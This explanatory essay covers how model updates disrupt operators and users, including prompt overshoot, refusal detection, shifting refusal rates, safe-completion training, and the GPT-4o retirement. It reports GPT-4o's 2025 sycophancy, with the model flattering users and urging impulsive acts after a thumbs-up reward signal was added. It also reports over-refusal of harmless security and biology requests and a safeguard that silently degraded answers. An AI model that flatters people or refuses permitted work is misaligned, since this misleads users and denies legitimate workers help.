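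Like the provider, an operator can fine-tune a model, training a copy of it on examples from its own business, such as past letters to customers in the house style. The training changes the numbers inside that copy, and the operator can't transfer those changes to a different model. It can keep the examples and train the new model on them, at some cost. But the examples may reflect the old model. If the operator chose many of them to cure a fault, such as long-windedness, training a concise new model on them could make it curt.

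### Instructions written to offset a flaw

Providers have documented the same overshoot with prompts. Suppose a travel company's assistant can look up live train times, and 60 of every 100 questions need a lookup. When the operator's instruction is "use the search tool when a customer asks about train times," the model searches for 30 of the 60 and makes up answers to the rest. The operator rewrites the instruction in capitals, adding "critical" and "must." Now the model searches for 55 of the 60, and also searches needlessly for 5 of the other 40, which the operator can tolerate.

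The provider then releases a model that pays closer attention to instructions. It would search for 58 of the 60 questions that need a lookup with the original, calm sentence. With the shouted one, it searches for all 60 and for 30 of the 40 that need no lookup, so a customer who asks whether dogs can travel has to wait for a timetable search. (The numbers are invented.) The operator's product has become slower and more expensive because the provider fixed a flaw.

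*Prompting best practices*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes almost exactly this case. According to the guide, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did, so prompts written to make a model use its tools more often may now make it use them too often. Anthropic recommends replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when..." It gives similar advice about "If in doubt, use [tool]" and about instructions to be more thorough, which it calls anti-laziness prompting. Its guides describe several other instructions that no longer suit newer models.

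| Instruction in an older prompt | What happens on a newer Claude model | Anthropic's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Finish with a step that verifies the work | Opus 5 already checks its work, and now checks too much | Delete the instruction |
| Avoid bullet points and heavy formatting | Fable 5.1 already formats less, and may drop structure the reader needs | Delete or shorten it |
| Keep progress messages brief | Fable 5.1 already writes fewer of them | Delete it and ask for updates |
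| Explain your reasoning in the reply | Fable 5 may refuse the request | Delete it and read the separate record of the model's thinking |

The changes also do not all go in the same direction. Anthropic describes its latest models as less wordy than their predecessors, except for Opus 5, which writes longer replies. An operator who switches models several times might need to ask for more detail, then for less. Anthropic publishes nine separate guides, each covering the peculiarities of one model or a pair of models.

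OpenAI gave a related warning when it released GPT-4.1 in 2025. Its guide, quoted in *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025), advised that prompts made for other models might not work immediately because GPT-4.1 followed instructions more closely and "implicit rules are no longer being as strongly inferred." Operators had relied on the older model to guess what they left out of their prompts, and GPT-4.1 did less of this guessing.

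Anthropic had this problem with its own programming assistant, Claude Code, which used to be instructed to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. Older models often wrote incorrect comments, so Anthropic accepted a rule that would not suit users who wanted full documentation. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The new prompt asks the model to match the comments in the surrounding code. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, which draws on captured prompts, reports that the prompt on Opus 4.8 shrank from 2,686 words to 830, or 514 with the memory feature turned off.

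"No measurable loss" means that the deleted rules had stopped helping, but it doesn't show that they did harm. Anthropic's evidence of harm is weaker. Its staff read transcripts in which the system prompt, the user's own files and the request contradicted each other, and the model had to work out which to follow. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that reusable instructions written for earlier models can make the output worse, but gives no figures. Anthropic also claims that deleting verification steps from prompts for Opus 5 saves computation with no loss in quality. These claims come from the company that sells the models, though it has little reason to invent problems that its customers will encounter when they upgrade.

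An offsetting instruction resembles a Windows shim, except that the operator writes it to cope with the provider's flaw. Microsoft can limit a shim to certain versions of a program, but a line in a prompt goes to whichever model the operator uses, unless the operator sends different prompts to different models, as Product Compass found in Claude Code. Doing that requires remembering why each line is there. Anthropic's engineers knew what their rule about comments was for, but a business whose prompt has grown for two years under several employees may not know which lines describe what it wants and which compensate for a model it no longer uses.

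Operators who worked hard to compensate for the inattention get a worse product from the correction until they edit their prompts, while those who did nothing get a better one. The edit may be as small as deleting one sentence, but the operator first has to notice the problem. An announced breaking change is easier to notice. Operators used to be able to write the opening words of Claude's reply, and some did so to force a format or to suppress an introduction such as "Here is the requested summary." Anthropic ended this option on the last turn of a conversation with its 4.6 models, and a request that still uses it returns an error. The operator learns of the change at the first call, whereas an instruction that overshoots produces no error.

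### Two companies that changed models

Tursio sells a search tool that lets employees ask questions about company databases in plain English. Tripathi and colleagues, who work at Tursio, describe moving the tool from GPT-4-32k, where it started in 2023, to newer models as OpenAI withdrew older ones. With the same prompts, all of the company's tests passed on GPT-4-32k, 98% passed on GPT-4.1, and 97.3% passed on GPT-4.5-preview.

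The failures match the kinds of dependence described above. The old prompt for turning part of a question into a database filter was a few short sentences and some examples, and GPT-4.1 followed it literally. When a question asked for something "over time," the model didn't sort the results by date because the prompt didn't include that instruction. It also shortened the names of database columns until they no longer matched the real ones. GPT-4.5-preview made the same errors and others, including replies in the wrong format and messages such as "could not find" that Tursio's software couldn't read. Tursio rewrote its prompts with explicit rules, including one to infer columns that the question only implied. Some prompts grew from a few lines to a page, and all the tests then passed on GPT-4.1.

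This is one company's account of its own product, and both perfect scores are less impressive than they look. Tursio had stabilized the old prompts on GPT-4-32k, so changing the model could only lower the score. When it moves to a new model, it revises the prompts until every test passes. The paper doesn't report how many tests there were.

The effect of a 2% failure rate depends on what each test covers, which is also unclear. Tursio makes an average of 33 language model calls per question. If 2% of individual calls went wrong, independently of one another, about 49% of questions would have hit at least one error (1 − 0.98^33). If each test covered a whole question, only 2% of questions would have failed, but with thousands of questions a day, that would still be dozens of failures. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and it says its method has since cut this to a couple of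 weeks.

Verint, which sells software for customer-service centers, has to move more than a dozen products to new AI models about every 12 months. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes moving one of them off Claude 3 Haiku. The product answers questions from a set of documents and handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions. Its software needs the model's replies in XML, a format that labels each part of a text, with a flag that shows when the model can't answer. Verint tried 11 other models that had passed its checks on privacy, licensing and cost. It dropped two because they couldn't produce the XML consistently, and a third could do so after Verint added examples to the prompt.

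Verint used a language model as an automatic judge to compare the answers, after first measuring how often its verdicts matched human grades. The best version of the judge approved about 90% of the correct answers in the company's own test set, but also about 38% of the wrong ones. It would therefore have been unsafe to accept the new model just because the judge scored it at least as high as the old one. Verint instead used the measured error rates to estimate the real difference between the models. Verint also depends on the model behind the judge. If it runs the judge on another model, the error rates will no longer apply, though it can reuse the human grades to measure them again.

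The result is the best evidence here against a pessimistic view of dependence. Verint's prompt, written for Claude 3 Haiku, carried over "surprisingly well." With the prompt unchanged apart from the added examples, Qwen3-32B, the model Verint chose as its main replacement, was about 10 percentage points more accurate on the company's test set and 6 points more accurate on a public one. Rewriting the prompt for another candidate, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, brought no clear gain. Rewriting it with an Amazon tool seemed to improve accuracy on the company's questions but reduced it on the public ones.

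Several differences from Tursio may explain this. Verint could choose among 11 models and discard the ones that broke its format, and its baseline was an old, modest model that newer ones could easily beat. A customer's question can be answered correctly in many wordings, while a database column has only one correct name. Verint also compared averages, which can hide individual answers that got worse. In Ma and colleagues' study, 10.9% of all predictions went from right to wrong in an update, a change called a negative flip, and 87.9% of the updates that raised overall accuracy still produced at least one.

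### Why random wording doesn't prevent dependence

A language model writes its reply one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it gives every possible next piece a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely pieces. Go's designers varied the order of a map's entries so that nobody could rely on it, and random word choice likewise keeps operators from relying on exact wording. Suppose that at each of 50 words the model has a 90% chance of choosing the same word as last time. The chance of getting the same 50 words again is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.5%, so an operator whose software expected an exact sentence would quickly find the mistake.

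A model's average behavior is more predictable than any single reply. Suppose its replies average 120 words and typically differ from that by about 40 (the standard deviation). The average of 1,000 replies will then be within about 2.5 words of 120 in 19 cases out of 20. An operator can safely design a screen or a budget around that length, and a correction that raises the average to 150 words will disrupt both. The same goes for how often the model uses headings or adds a warning.

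The riskiest habits are the ones a model almost always follows, because its random variation rarely produces an exception for an operator to notice. If a model leaves out an introduction in 999 of 1,000 replies, an operator who tests 50 replies has a 95% chance of never seeing one. The operator will then write code that assumes replies never include an introduction.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured how much of the change between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 was random. They put about 1,500 multiple-choice opinion questions to each version twice at a low temperature. Between the two runs, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed, and 7.0% of the June version's did. Between March and June, 27% changed. Ma and colleagues found that 63.8% of newly wrong labels were on comments where the model had given the same answer in all 20 trial runs, so the errors weren't confined to uncertain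 cases.

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's replies nearly repeatable, but Commey notes that they can still vary slightly because of how the hardware rounds numbers and groups requests together. Tests that compare a reply with a stored copy are therefore unreliable. Operators have to measure how often replies meet a requirement instead, which takes many more test cases. Suppose a model follows a format 98% of the time and an update lowers this to 95%. A test of 100 replies that raises an alarm at five or more failures would give a false alarm about 5% of the time before the update and would miss the decline about 44% of the time.

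## What happens when refusals are corrected

Providers train models to refuse requests for help with weapons, crimes and other harm, and they correct these refusals in two directions. If a model was too cautious, and refused to tell a novelist how a poison works, the provider trains it to refuse less. If it was too permissive, the provider trains it to refuse more or adds a filter. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that over the same three months of 2023, GPT-4 became less willing to answer sensitive questions and GPT-3.5 became more willing.

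When a correction makes a model refuse less, it surprises operators who relied on the model's caution without writing that down. Suppose a clinic's booking assistant has always declined to advise on doses, so the clinic never gave it a rule about them. After the correction, the assistant starts giving dosing advice. Patients rarely complain about getting an answer, so the clinic may not find out for months. When a correction makes a model refuse more, it surprises people whose honest work resembles the work the provider wants to stop, such as security engineers and virologists, but they usually find out the same day.

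### What operators build on a refusal

The crudest way to detect a refusal is to look for set phrases. An operator's program searches each reply for "I'm sorry, but I can't" or "I'm unable to," and if it finds one, it hides the reply, shows its own message or sends the request to another model. Researchers count refusals the same way. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of refusals that affect people defending computer systems, counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list about inability, policy, ethics and misuse. When three of the authors labeled 200 replies by hand, the list matched their majority verdict 80.0% of the time and flagged more refusals than they did. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with human labelers on 90.0% of replies, compared with 96.3% for WildGuard, a classifier (a program that sorts text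 into categories).

Phrase matching works best on older models, which often refused in nearly the same words each time. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorted refusals by the reason the model gave. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals and often used something close to a template, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals. A list of phrases collected from GPT-4o would probably work badly on a newer model. When the list misses a refusal, the program treats it as an answer and reports no error, because the refusal is valid text. An online shop might then publish "I don't think it would be right to write this" as a product description.

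Other operators use a refusal as the cue to bring in a person. Suppose an insurer's assistant declines 2% of its 10,000 daily conversations, so staff pick up 200 a day. If a correction doubles the refusals, everyone notices because the queue doubles. If it halves them, the monthly figures improve, and the service may improve too. But some of the 100 customers a day who no longer reach a person may have been asking about things the insurer wanted a person to handle, and the insurer would find this out only if somebody read the transcripts.

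An operator may also rely on the model's caution instead of building a filter, and that caution can disappear when the model is updated. For *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked models to score the reliability of an ethnonationalist, pseudo-scientific statement. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs in one round of tests and 3 of 20 in another. Its successor, GPT-5.2 Chat, refused in none of 20, and the average score rose from about 17 to 24.5. Even if the true refusal rate had stayed at 15%, 20 runs without a refusal would happen only about 4% of the time (0.85^20), so luck is an unlikely explanation. An operator with a fact-checking tool would have started receiving a score in the requested format where it had sometimes received a refusal.

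The same study found that refusals can differ between the web and the API even without a correction. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the web but returned a score of 25 every time through the API. An operator who tried the question in the chat window before building on the API would have relied on refusals that the API version didn't give.

A product can also depend on answers that the next version of a model refuses to give. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell from a recording that the speaker was a child, which a service might use to decide what to show. While the researchers were collecting data in May 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview and replaced it with gpt-audio. They asked the new model whether each speaker was over 13 and whether each was over 18, and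 it refused all 924 attempts at each question, without a warning or error code.

The effect on a product would depend on how its programmers had decided to handle a non-answer. If the product treats the speaker as a child, no child is classed as an adult, but every adult gets the children's version. If it treats the speaker as an adult, every child gets the adult version. The choice also mattered with the old model, GPT-4o Audio Preview, which classed children as over 13 in 42.5% of its usable answers on one set of six-second clips. That error rate becomes 14.7% if non-answers count as "child" and 80.1% if they count as "adult."

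gpt-audio may not have been following a stricter policy. When the researchers asked it to estimate an age, it sometimes offered to help and asked for the clip they had already sent, so they couldn't rule out that the audio never arrived. The old model had also refused 94.0% of the over-13 questions on the clips sent to both models. An operator would have had to investigate to learn whether the cause was a stricter policy or missing audio.

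Failures are easier to see in a chain of automated steps. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes protein-design systems in which a language model runs a series of specialized programs. If the model refuses at any step, the chain stops and the researcher gets no result, rather than a slightly worse one.

### Partial answers in place of flat refusals

With GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI changed how its models refuse. Its earlier model o3 had learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer in full or refuse, so its response depended too much on how the request was worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of two requests for the same details about igniting a firework charge from a distance. o3 gave numbers and parts in response to the one that reads like an engineering exercise, but gave a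 one-sentence refusal to the one that opens with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance."

The new method, safe-completion training, judges the reply instead of the request. In the first stage, the model learns from examples to choose among a full answer, general guidance without operational detail (the safe completion), and a refusal with a short reason and some alternatives. In the second stage, it writes its own replies and other models score them. Each reply gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

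r = h × s

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as pointing to a safer way of reaching the same goal. Suppose somebody asks for detailed instructions for something dangerous. With invented scores, complete instructions might get h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A one-line refusal is safe but nearly useless, so it might get h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. General guidance might get h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model away from flat refusals and towards safe partial answers where they exist.

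OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related ChatGPT prompts and used a model to grade four replies to each. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 points on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the team also trained a pair that differed only in safety training. In that pair, the new method improved safety on the unclear prompts and kept it about the same on the others, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than a point on a four-point scale, because the model now offered warnings and alternatives.

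The remaining mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. OpenAI graded its own models, but it also hired outside reviewers who did not see its policy. They judged 90% of replies from the new model in the matched pair safe, against 87% for the old one, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%. The improvement in helpfulness looks solid, but the safety gain in the matched pair is smaller than the comparison with o3 suggests.

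Phrase matching works poorly on these replies. GPT-5's answer about the fireworks begins "Sorry—I can't help with detailed, actionable instructions," then names the relevant safety standards, suggests what to ask a supplier and offers a circuit template without numbers. A program that searches for "I can't help" discards the whole reply, including the useful parts, while one that searches only for "I'm sorry, but I can't" passes it on as a complete answer.

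Some partial answers contain no apology. Under OpenAI's revised policy, a model may answer a question about car thieves' methods with a broad overview, which a phrase matcher will count as a full answer. The operator's refusal count falls, which looks like an improvement, but the program can't identify the incomplete answers. Weidener and colleagues found that 9 of 18 leading models gave partial help, with caveats, on the study's riskiest biology prompts, and that a simple refuse-or-comply measure could not detect this. A longer list of phrases won't solve the problem. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, even the human labelers disagreed about partial answers.

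### Refusal signals that software can read

Providers now offer a documented signal in place of the accidental one. OpenAI lets operators require replies to follow a fixed structure, such as a form with named fields. A refusal may not fit that structure, so the API puts it in a separate field called "refusal," and the operator's code only has to check whether that field is filled. The value "content_filter" marks a reply that OpenAI's filter interrupted.

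The `refusal` field covered fewer cases than some developers expected. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, they complained that the field stayed empty when the model refused. One had thought OpenAI's announcement applied to every request, and eventually got a filled field by sending a request that required a strict structure.

Anthropic's newer models have classifiers that can stop a request before or during the reply. The API then gives "refusal" as the reason the reply ended, along with a category, such as "cyber" or "bio," and an explanation in plain English. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells operators to display this explanation but not to parse it, because the wording isn't stable. The warning is sensible, but Hyrum's law predicts that some operators will parse the explanation anyway.

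An operator can still miss the signal because, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a blocked request returns the web's standard success code, so a team that monitors only errors won't see it. The signal also covers only refusals by the classifiers. When the model itself refuses, it does so in ordinary text. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) measured both kinds of refusal on OR-Bench-Hard, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Claude Opus 5's classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the model refused a further 6.2% in its own words. An operator who deleted its list of phrases and relied on the signal would have missed about a quarter of these refusals.

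The provider must also choose to signal when a safeguard has changed an answer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that weakened some answers without telling anyone when a request looked like an attempt to copy the model or build a competing one. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers objected that a deliberately weakened answer looked like an ordinary mistake and could distort their evaluations. Policy analyst Dean Ball wrote that it "could silently damage all sorts of work, including some of my own." Anthropic apologized within days and began visibly moving such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It warned that visible safeguards may be easier to get around and raise more false alarms. The researchers had the better argument, because an operator can plan for a refusal but may spend days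 looking for the cause of a fault that the provider introduced deliberately.

### How far refusal rates move between versions

Refusal rates can change a lot between neighboring versions. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate an environment in text, Claude Fable 5 refused 80.21% of the items and Fable 5.1 refused 40.93%. Restrictions on cyber content caused 99.40% of the study's 3,696 refusals. The two versions scored about the same on the items they answered, 36.84% and 36.62%, though they answered different sets. An operator who counted every refusal as a failure would therefore have seen success rise from about 7% to about 22% with hardly any change in the model's skill.

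Refusal rates changed just as much between older open models. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to do harmless tasks while adopting a persona, such as a person of a particular background. On a task about offensive language, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused 87.36% of the time, while a smaller Llama 3 model refused 23.45%. Later Llama 3 models almost never refused. Google's Gemma 2, by contrast, refused much more than the first Gemma.

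| Test | Earlier model | Refused | Later model | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GlobeBench* | Claude Fable 5 | 80.2% | Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.9% |
| *GlobeBench* | Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4% |
| *No for Some, Yes for Others*, offensive language | Llama 2 (13B) | 87.4% | Llama 3 (8B) | 23.5% |
| *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, both rounds | GPT-5.1 Chat | 9 of 40 runs | GPT-5.2 Chat | 0 of 20 runs |
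| Stewart and colleagues, "over 13?" | GPT-4o Audio Preview | 94.0% | gpt-audio | 100% |

Most of these changes reduce refusals, and *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also found far fewer default refusals in updated GPT and Claude models than in their predecessors. But operators can't assume the trend will hold in their own subject area. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 protein-design tasks and applied each to a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and one from a tightly controlled pathogen or toxin. They scored each model on Youden's J, which here is roughly the share of the riskiest requests it refused minus the share of harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% below earlier versions and was no better at refusing the riskiest requests, so it most likely refused more of the harmless ones. Some such changes may be accidental, since training on one behavior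 can alter others.

Providers have a commercial reason to refuse less. *RAW* (2026) used records of real conversations to estimate how much a refusal lowers the chance that a user keeps talking. The drop was 17.4 percentage points with the original GPT-4 of March 2023, 13.4 with the November 2023 release, and 9.8 with the January 2024 release. Refusals of the riskiest requests rose over the same releases and then partly fell back, so the smaller effect can't simply be a result of fewer refusals. Users may have got used to refusals, or later ones may have been gentler.

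### Different refusals for different customers

In computer security, a request for working attack code may come from a criminal or from somebody testing their own company's defenses. Under a single refusal policy, a model must either refuse the testers or help the criminals. As models became better at attacking software in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to vary the policy by customer.

IT Brief describes three levels of access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Most people get the standard version. People can join Trusted Access for Cyber if OpenAI has checked their identity and defensive work. They get fewer automatic refusals for tasks such as analyzing malware, but OpenAI still blocks them from using the model to steal passwords, deploy malware or attack other people's systems. The most permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, is for specialized work such as authorized attacks on a client's systems. Axios'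 *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that OpenAI was limiting the preview of this version to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure.

Anthropic divides access between two models. According to the company, Claude Fable 5 has classifiers that can decline a request, and Claude Mythos 5 does not. Anthropic also runs a verification program for security professionals whose work is obstructed by the safeguards on its Opus models.

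These arrangements resemble a Windows shim, because the exception applies only to those on a list. They also make the implicit interface differ between customers. Suppose a security company develops a tool on its approved account, then sells it to businesses that connect their own ordinary accounts. The tool would pass all of the company's tests, but the model would refuse half of its requests when a customer used it. The company's engineers couldn't reproduce the problem without an unapproved account.

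Legitimate users have lost a good deal. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* tells people doing security work on Fable 5 and 5.1 to expect frequent switches to an older model, and recommends neither model for professional biology or drug development. The classifiers also read files and search results, so a document can trigger a block even when the user's own words would not. Anthropic charges for some refused requests, including those in biology, where it measures few false alarms. It doesn't charge for cyber requests it blocks before the reply begins, which suggests that honest users trigger that classifier more often.

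In return, Anthropic could offer the general public a class of model it had previously given only to a few vetted partners. According to WinBuzzer, Anthropic says more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no switch. That is a large gain for the company and most of its customers. The harm the blocks prevent is much harder to measure, because nobody can count the attacks that would otherwise have happened.

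When a new model refuses a request, people can often still get an answer from an older one. Operators can set Anthropic's API to resend a refused request to another Claude model, and Anthropic's apps do so by default. In 2025, Anthropic suggested that operators who often got refusals from Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 try Sonnet 4, an older model with different restrictions. This works only while the provider keeps the older model running.

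## What happens when tone and personality are corrected

Providers also correct how a model talks, for example when it flatters people, lectures them or sounds cold. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT from May 2024 to August 2025. OpenAI reversed one change to the model's personality within days. When the company later replaced the model, users protested until OpenAI brought it back, and some were still protesting eight months after its final retirement.

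### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Friday, April 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed ChatGPT's system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

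Users' approval helped cause the sycophancy. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A modest shift in the signals' weights can change which reply scores higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the reward, the honest reply scores higher, 0.77 to 0.72. If it counts for 70%, the flattering reply does, 0.76 to 0.71.

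The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, while some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' feedback and later called that the wrong decision. Users' preference for agreeable answers had helped produce the flaw, so asking users whether they liked the new version was a poor way to detect it.

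The rollback did not provoke protests like the later ones, probably because users had only a few days to get used to the April version. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the withdrawn replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous." It also promised a choice of several default personalities, since no single one could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

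### Withdrawal, return and retirement

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, made it the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o without notice. It also removed the menu for choosing an older model. People protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o and filled an online question session held by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, while Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026) gives five days. Both may be right, since a Chinese history of the campaign, ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, says that Altman gave way quickly and the model returned a few days later. Only paying customers got it back, as Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* notes.

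*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes another dispute that September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models partway through a conversation that turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the person had selected. OpenAI had announced such a system a few weeks earlier as a safety measure. For people who used GPT-4o for company or comfort, the system replaced the model in the conversations they cared about most. They started a new petition asking OpenAI to stop passing off another model as GPT-4o.

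On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said it was doing so because its newer models now offered what people had missed and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

Clubic pointed out that 0.1% of 800 million users is 800,000 people. The real number may be lower, because OpenAI has usually counted users by the week and the 0.1% is a daily share. A petition objected that the percentage understated demand, because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o and ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5. If one user in 20 paid (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Either way, many people still depended on the model, as Hyrum's law would predict for one so widely used.

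OpenAI at first left the API unchanged, so in principle anyone with some technical skill could keep using GPT-4o there. But Wu notes that developers could reach the later version people knew from ChatGPT only through an alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI shut down on February 17. The company never published a snapshot of that version. The newest GPT-4o snapshot dates from November 2024, and critics quoted in National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* said the models left in the API lacked the conversational depth of the version they had lost.

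OpenAI is also retiring the snapshots. ITHome reported that the first one, from May 2024, would shut down on October 23, 2026, and OpenAI lists January 14, 2027, as the shutdown date for the other two.

Meanwhile, the campaign has reduced its demands. Its main petition, which had 23,930 signatures in October 2026, asks OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available. A February petition, with 472 signatures, asks the company to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others can run it. That month, about 30 people held a vigil with paper cranes outside OpenAI's San Francisco offices. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked for the weights of the March 2025 version or, failing that, a promise not to delete them. According to ITHome, OpenAI has not replied.

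### A tool, a manner of speech and a relationship

The protesters had lost different things. Some used GPT-4o for work, and their prompts and routines no longer gave the same results. Others missed its way of talking, which seemed warm and relaxed to them, while GPT-5 seemed stiff. Still others felt that they had lost somebody. These losses call for different remedies, so they should be considered separately, although many people suffered more than one.

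Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the first wave of protest by collecting the English-language posts on X that carried the hashtag between August 6 and 14, 2025, a total of 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 13% of posts showed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, about 27% showed relational attachment, and 6.3% showed both. One person who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business." Another, who had named the model Rui, wrote of its successor, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

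The 13% probably overstates how many people had lost a tool in the ordinary sense. Lai's instrumental group includes 143 posts in which people said the model made them feel respected or understood. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, were coded for getting more work done. The 27% may understate how many were attached to the model. A third of all posts were coded as treating GPT-4o as more than a tool, but Lai's totals add up only if she left that code out of the relational group.

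The study has other weaknesses. Ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts, so a few devoted people could have shifted the percentages considerably. The two researchers agreed on 94.9% of their yes-or-no decisions, but most themes were rare, so both would usually have answered "no" and often agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged only about 0.51.

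Wu's study is much larger, covering 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, written between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the retired model, sorted the posts into categories that Wu had defined. Of the posts, 22,879 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or for opposing the changes to it, and each could count towards up to two reasons.

| What people said they had lost | Lai: share of all 1,482 posts | Wu: share of the 22,879 posts giving a reason |
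|---|---|---|
| A working tool | 13% | 11.4% |
| A manner of speech | No separate figure | 30.6% |
| A relationship | 27% | 36.7% |

The columns have different denominators, so only the order within each is worth comparing. Wu's category for the first row also covers both help with work and everyday life and the shared history people had built up with the model. The categories overlap heavily. Of the posts that praised GPT-4o's way of answering, 42% also mentioned trust or a relationship, as did 63% of the posts that mentioned practical support.

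Wu's reliability checks are unfinished. One person has recoded the reasons in 200 posts, and agreement with the majority label from five AI models ranged from a kappa of 0.52 to 0.80 on the main categories. Both studies also include only people who posted under a protest hashtag, so they can show what the protesters cared about but not how many GPT-4o users felt the same.

### How the protest changed the newer models

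OpenAI let paying customers use GPT-4o for another six months before retiring it, and changed its successors in the meantime. According to the retirement announcement, customers said they needed more time to move some work, such as developing creative ideas, and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. OpenAI says this feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company says it improved their personality and their help with creative work, and added settings that let people choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm.

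This is OpenAI's own account, from a post justifying the retirement. The company had promised a choice of personalities in April 2025, more than three months before it first withdrew GPT-4o, so the protest wasn't the only reason for the settings. It probably made the work more urgent and showed OpenAI what to adjust. OpenAI credits "a subset of Plus and Pro users," who pay for ChatGPT. It doesn't mention free users, who may have had less influence.

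The settings were a sensible response to the loss of a manner of speech, although a warmer model can also be less accurate. They didn't satisfy everyone. One Reddit user quoted by Mint called GPT-5.2 patronizing and complained that it constantly tried to calm things down. People who settled on GPT-5.1 soon had to switch again, because it left ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

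### Replika in 2023

Companies that sell AI companions had faced this problem earlier. Luka markets its Replika app as a friend who cares, and roughly half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. In 2023, Luka tightened the app's age checks and removed erotic role-play, a subscriber feature, worldwide without advance notice.

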